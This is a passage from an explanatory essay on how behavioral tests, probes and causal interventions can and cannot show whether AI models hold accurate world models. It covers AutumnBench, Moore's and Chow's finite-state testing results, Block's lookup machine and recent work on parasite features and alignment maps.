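The human score of 90.2 percent is higher than a typical participant's. About 20 of the 517 participants attempted each problem, and Warrier and colleagues used the 80th-percentile score for each. On a pass-or-fail problem, this gives full marks if about a quarter of the people succeeded. Even 20 people guessing at random would get full marks on roughly a fifth of the masked-frame problems. Each model had only one attempt per problem. The researchers chose the 80th percentile because some paid participants make little effort. That concern is reasonable, but the gap between an ordinary participant and the models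 must be smaller than the reported one.

People also explored differently from the models. Resets and waiting each made up about 12.5 percent of people's distinct actions, but together they made up less than 7 percent of each 2025 model's. Claude Sonnet 4 never reset 31 of the 43 worlds. After a reset, people tended to repeat much of what they had just done, as someone would when testing a hypothesis by changing one thing.

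Poor exploration can't explain most of the models' failures, though. Claude Sonnet 4 triggered 82.5 percent of the worlds' conditional rules at least once, and even Qwen3 triggered 69.3 percent. Models often saw a rule take effect and still failed the test. When the masked frames contradicted the rules they had inferred earlier, they tended to keep those rules. This is some of the best evidence that their world models were wrong, because the correct information was available to them.

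The format may have made the tasks harder for the models. People saw moving colored grids, while the models read each grid as a list of color names. According to the prompt, the models could see only the most recent states and had a scratchpad for notes, but the paper says elsewhere that they received the full history. If the prompt was accurate, an agent that took poor notes would look like one with a poor world model.

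The researchers also tried four versions of the instructions on 24 of the tasks. Claude Sonnet 4's average score ranged from 0.06 to 0.26 across the versions, and o3's from 0.15 to 0.22. With so few tasks, much of this variation could be chance. No model came close to the human score with any version.

These scores don't measure how the models would do if they could run code. A single line of Python can convert base-nine numbers, so a model with an interpreter could solve all of Wu and colleagues' sums if it understood the rule well enough to write that line. This would be legitimate, but the interpreter would do the carrying. In AutumnBench, a model could in principle write a simulator of each world and test its guesses against it. The simulator would be an explicit world model that researchers could inspect directly.

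A perfect simulator doesn't guarantee a good score. Warrier and colleagues built an agent with access to the program behind each world, and it did significantly worse than the human benchmark on all three tests. For planning, it searched only ten steps ahead. For change detection, it took random actions, which sometimes never triggered the changed rule. Since the agent's world model was exact, its failures came from how it searched and gathered evidence. A language model's low score could have the same cause.

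## What behavior and internal evidence can each prove

A score on a behavioral test doesn't prove that a system has or lacks a world model. The AutumnBench agent, for example, scored low even though it had an exact simulator. Mathematicians and philosophers worked out most of the reasons for these limits long before transformers existed, and some of their arguments also apply to evidence from inside a network.

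### Experiments on a sealed machine

In *Gedanken-Experiments on Sequential Machines* (1956), Edward Moore imagined a sealed box containing a machine with finitely many states. An experimenter can give the machine inputs and record its outputs but can't open the box.

Such experiments can identify the machine only up to equivalent behavior. Suppose a walker starts in the middle of a line of three positions and can step left or right. A step off either end is illegal and leaves the walker where it is. One machine tracks the walker with three states, one for each position. Another uses four, with separate states for reaching the middle from the left and from the right. Both machines permit the same steps after any sequence of moves, so no experiment can show which one is being tested.

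Moore also proved that, for any finite experiment, some other machine would have given the same outputs so far but will behave differently later. For example, a machine could follow the rules for 1,000 steps and then permit everything. It needs many more states than a machine that always follows the rules, because it has to count the steps, so a limit on the number of states would exclude it.

### How many tests are enough

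In *Testing Software Design Modeled by Finite-State Machines*, Chow (1978) showed that a finite set of tests can prove two machines equivalent if the number of states is limited. He wanted to check software designs, but the theorem also applies to comparing an unknown network with a known environment. The tester must know the true machine, which has n states, and must know that the tested machine has at most m states. Every test starts from the same initial state.

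Each test has up to three parts. It begins with a route that reaches one of the true machine's states or takes one step out of it. Then come up to m − n arbitrary inputs, which expose any extra states. It ends with a short sequence that distinguishes one state from another, like a member of the Myhill-Nerode boundary. If there are k possible inputs and w distinguishing sequences, the number of tests is at most

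(1 + nk) × w × (1 + k + k² + … + k^(m−n)).

For the walker, n = 3 and k = 2. A step left (L) is illegal only at the left end and a step right (R) only at the right end, so these two steps distinguish all the positions. The routes are the empty route, L, R, LL, LR, RL and RR. If the tested machine has at most three states, the tester adds L or R to each of the seven routes, which gives 14 sequences. Six of these are the beginnings of longer ones, so the tester only needs to run the eight possible three-step walks. A machine with at most three states that judges every step of those walks correctly will judge every step correctly on walks of any length.

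Shorter tests would not be enough. Suppose a faulty machine moves the walker from the left end straight to the right end on a step right. Its output is correct on every two-step walk, although these walks include every step from every position. But it wrongly rejects the last step of LRR. Chow points out that testing every transition catches wrong outputs but can miss transitions to the wrong state. The next-token test has the same weakness.

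The limit on states matters too. Suppose another faulty machine has a fourth state, a copy of the left end that it enters when the walker bumps into the left wall. From this copy, a step right leads to the right end instead of the middle. The machine passes all eight tests but fails on LLRR. A tester who had allowed for four states would have run all 16 four-step walks and caught the error. Each additional state doubles the number of walks in this example, so allowing for 100 states would take about 10³⁰ walks.

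Chow applied the method by hand to three designs, assuming each time that the correct version had no extra states. A module with five states and four inputs needed 48 tests, which revealed an error that simpler kinds of test could miss. A telephone system with 11 states needed 135, and a graphics language with seven states but 18 inputs needed about 400.

For a large network, nobody has a useful limit on the number of states. Peleska (2008) notes in a tutorial that hardware always limits the number of states, but that the limit is far too large for practical equivalence tests. The taxi automaton has about 21 million states and eight directions, so the routes alone would number about 168 million. Allowing for ten extra states would multiply the tests by 1.2 billion, and a transformer could have vastly more. If each of the 1,600 activations in one layer were stored in 16 bits, that layer alone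 could take 2²⁵⁶⁰⁰ values.

Testers can still estimate how often a model fails. If it makes no mistakes on 3,000 random walks, we can be about 95 percent confident that its error rate on such walks is below 0.1 percent. This bound does not apply to walks chosen in another way. The chess models failed far more often when an opponent searched for their mistakes.

Under the stronger assumptions of *General agents contain world models*, an experimenter can estimate the environment's transition probabilities from the agent's behavior. The experimenter asks the agent to choose between two goals: making an action lead to a certain state at most k times in n tries, or making it do so more than k times. The value of k at which the agent changes its choice gives the estimate.

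### A machine that looks up every answer

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block argued that even perfect behavior does not show how a machine works. He imagined a machine that holds typed conversations of limited length. Its programmers have listed every sensible conversation of that length, and at each turn the machine finds one that begins with the lines typed so far and types the next line. The machine would seem as intelligent as a person, but Block concluded that all the intelligence belonged to the programmers.

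Nobody could build this machine because the list would be too long. Block accepted this, but his argument that intelligence is more than a capacity for certain behavior only requires the machine to be possible in principle.

For a real network, however, size is relevant evidence. A table that used four bits to record the legal moves after each of the 1.6 billion twenty-step walks on the three-by-three grid would take 0.8 gigabytes. A network with 100,000 16-bit weights has only 0.2 megabytes, so it could not store the answers one by one. If it answered correctly after nearly all these walks, it would have to be using some regularity in them.

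Several shortcuts could each work for many walks, so that regularity need not be a map of the grid. Success on many unfamiliar inputs is therefore good evidence against a plain lookup table, but weaker evidence for any particular alternative.

### Competence and performance

In 1965 the linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished competence, a speaker's knowledge of a language, from performance, the use of that knowledge on a particular occasion. People who know English grammar still lose track of long sentences. Similarly, the taxi model drove off the streets even though it contained a largely accurate map.

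This distinction can easily become an excuse for any failure. Anyone who blames a failure on performance rather than competence should say what got in the way, remove it and see whether the system improves. GPT-4 improved in one such check, where worked examples more than doubled its score on base-nine addition. If removing the suspected obstacles doesn't help, the simplest explanation is that the system lacks the competence.

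### Facts that a network contains but doesn't use

Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, give a simple proof that a network may not use what a probe finds. They imagine copying a language model and adding one neuron, which is at −1 when the subject of a sentence is masculine and +1 when it is feminine. A probe could read the subject's gender perfectly from this neuron, but the neuron has no outgoing connections, so the copy behaves exactly like the original.

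A powerful probe can also learn the answers itself. In 2019 John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed detecting this with control tasks. They gave each word the same random label wherever it appeared and trained a probe to predict the labels. Because the labels were random, the probe could succeed only by memorizing each word's label.

They called the difference between a probe's accuracy on the real task and on the control task its selectivity. For example, if a probe identified parts of speech 97 percent of the time and random labels 93 percent of the time, its selectivity would be only four points, and we could learn little about the network from the 97 percent accuracy. In their experiments, linear probes were more selective than small neural networks, which memorized the random labels much more easily.

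Control tasks work less well for board games because most positions never recur. If every position had its own random label, even a very powerful probe would fail on new positions. The same probe could still pass the real task by working out the board from a record of the moves, so high selectivity would not rule out that the probe, rather than the network, did the computation. It is more useful to compare a probe of the trained network with a probe of an untrained one or of the raw list of moves.

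The result also depends on what the researcher looks for. A probe may fail simply because the researcher chose the wrong labels, as happened with the linear probes for black and white discs in Othello.

### Swapping part of one run into another

Causal interventions can show things that probes alone can't, such as whether the accurate board state in a chess model's last layer affects its moves. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) develops a general theory of such experiments, partly to keep researchers from telling "just-so" stories about what networks do.

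The researcher first proposes an algorithm that might explain the network's answers. For the walker on the line, the algorithm could work out the position and then list the legal steps. The researcher runs the network on two walks, one ending at the far left of the line and the other at the far right, then copies the part of the activations that supposedly holds the position from the second run into the first. If the network follows the algorithm, it should now reject a step right instead of a step left. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps that produce the answer the algorithm predicts.

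Networks often spread a variable such as position across many neurons. Researchers therefore use a reversible function φ, called an alignment map, to convert the activations into new coordinates. They swap some of these coordinates and convert the result back with φ⁻¹. In distributed alignment search, a common method, a learning algorithm adjusts φ so that the swaps give the predicted answers as often as possible. But φ may learn to produce those answers itself.

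Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) showed that this danger is serious in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*. They proved that if φ can be any reversible function, then for any network that solves a task and any algorithm for that task, some φ makes the two match perfectly. The proof assumes that the possible inputs can be listed, that different inputs always produce different activations, and that every layer has activations that would lead to each output. The network must also have enough neurons, in the right order, to hold the algorithm's steps.

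This works roughly because the activations identify the input, so φ can compute from them anything the algorithm would compute. Every output is also reachable, so φ⁻¹ can turn the swapped coordinates into activations that produce the algorithm's answer. A network that had memorized every walk would therefore match an algorithm that tracks the walker's position. If φ were unrestricted, interventions could not distinguish memorization from position tracking any better than behavior does.

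The theorem guarantees only that a suitable φ exists, but Sutter and colleagues also found such maps in practice. In one task, a sentence introduces two people, such as Juana and Kristi, and then says that Kristi gave something to someone. The model should continue with "Juana". The proposed algorithm finds the repeated name and answers with the other.

The researchers tested a 410-million-parameter language model at different stages of training. It began to do the task only after about 3,000 training steps. But when φ was an eight-layer network, the swaps almost always succeeded at every stage, even before training began, so φ must have been supplying the missing ability. When φ was linear, accuracy roughly followed the model's own progress and came close to perfect only in the fully trained model.

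The main Othello and taxi experiments are less vulnerable to this problem because they used no map trained to make the edits succeed. The directions for the edits came from probes or averages that were only meant to identify a square or an intersection.

### How a linear map can mislead

Restricting φ to linear functions avoids the theorem but can still give false results. *Parasite Features* shows this with the idle gender neuron and a direction in the language model's activations that controls whether the model continues with "is" or "are". A linear map can combine the two, although the model never uses gender to choose the verb.

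For example, suppose the gender neuron g is −2 for "man" and +2 for "woman", and the verb direction v is −1 for "is" and +1 for "are". The map's new coordinates are the sum g + v and the difference g − v. For "The man next to the counter", g = −2 and v = −1, so the sum is −3 and the difference is −1. For "The woman next to the counter", g = 2 and v = −1, so the sum is 1.

The researcher copies the woman's sum into the man's run and leaves the difference at −1. Solving g + v = 1 and g − v = −1 gives g = 0 and v = 1, so the model now writes "are". The map created this apparent effect of the subject's gender on the verb.

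In this example, ordinary behavior exposes the mistake because the unedited model writes "is" after both subjects. A false explanation that agreed with the model's ordinary behavior would be harder to detect. Sutter, Yao and colleagues report that distributed alignment search, using linear maps, found parasite features in two practical tasks, grammatical agreement and two-digit addition.

A successful swap also may not show where the network stores each variable. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) notes that a network and an algorithm can agree under matching interventions without an established link between each variable and a particular part of the network. Researchers need that link to monitor or repair one part.

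### The same picture from two different networks

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025), by Akarsh Kumar, Jeff Clune and colleagues, compared networks with nearly the same outputs. Each network drew one picture by converting each pixel's coordinates into a color. Some came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures over many generations by choosing the ones they liked. The researchers trained other networks by gradient descent to draw the same pictures.

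The pictures were almost identical, but the networks were very different inside. In a Picbreeder network that drew a skull, changing one connection could open or close the mouth without spoiling the rest of the face. Changes to the network trained by gradient descent tended to distort the picture in ways that made less sense. Kumar and colleagues call the gradient-trained network's internal structure fractured, because it handles one regularity in several unconnected places, and entangled, because it mixes features that should be independent.

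Testing more inputs would not help here, because the two networks' outputs are almost identical at every pixel. Further training might reveal a difference, since the Picbreeder network would probably learn more easily to draw the skull with an open mouth. The inductive bias probe tests for this kind of difference.

The result shows that good outputs don't guarantee good internal structure. It is weaker evidence about large models, which learn from far more than one picture. The Picbreeder networks were also unusual because people had selected their ancestors for many different pictures.

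### Making internal claims harder to satisfy

Researchers can restrict the map between algorithm and network to linear functions. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) gives the usual reason, which is that later parts of a system can easily use information that a linear function can read. According to the paper, no pretrained large language model was known to represent a causal variable non-linearly, although researchers had found such representations in small recurrent networks. A linear map is therefore a sensible first choice for language models, but it could miss a variable that a network stores non-linearly. Sutter and colleagues recommend deciding case by case, since nobody has a general rule for how complex the map may be.

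Another safeguard is to test the map on cases unlike those used to find it. Sutter and colleagues trained φ on sentences with one set of names, and its accuracy was low on sentences with different names. φ had evidently learned something about the particular names rather than a general mechanism in the network. Held-out cases are less likely to expose a parasite feature. If one direction separates men from women in new sentences and another still controls the verb, the false connection will keep working.

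The best check on a proposed mechanism is whether it predicts ordinary behavior that wasn't used to find it. If a language model chooses verbs by gender, changing "man" to "woman" in the text should change the verb, with no edit to the activations. Blocking the Sokoban agent's planned route with a wall would be a similar check. A mistaken account of the mechanism could pass many intervention tests, but it would be unlikely to predict surprising behavior repeatedly.

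### Access, cost and the use of a result

The methods also differ in what they require and what they are good for:

| Method | Access needed | Use of the true state | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioral test | Outputs, preferably with probabilities | To judge the answers | Where the system fails |
| Probe | Activations | To label the training examples | What information the network contains |
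| Causal intervention | Activations that the researcher can edit | To predict the effect of an edit | What information affects the output |

Outside researchers often have to rely on behavior because they can't see a commercial model's weights or activations. Sometimes they can't even get its probabilities, as in the seating puzzles. Anyone with enough computing power can examine a model with publicly released weights, but finding and testing a mechanism usually takes specialists a lot of work.

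Behavioral tests are easier to run and to repeat on many models, so they suit comparisons. They take a lot of work when failures are rare or when people have to judge the answers. Chow's method doesn't require a program that computes the correct responses, but without one a person has to compare each response with the specification. He had carefully checked only a small number of the 135 tests for the telephone system when he published.

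All three methods are harder to use when nobody knows the true state, although the compression test needs less information than most. A probe normally needs a label for every training example, so researchers can't easily use one to find a variable nobody has thought of.

Whether behavioral or internal evidence matters more depends on the decision. Someone choosing a navigation system needs to know how often it fails when roads are closed, and a detour test measures this directly. An engineer who wants to fix the failures needs to know whether the system has learned the street layout incorrectly or has lost track of the car's position, because more training on the layout would do little to fix a tracking problem.
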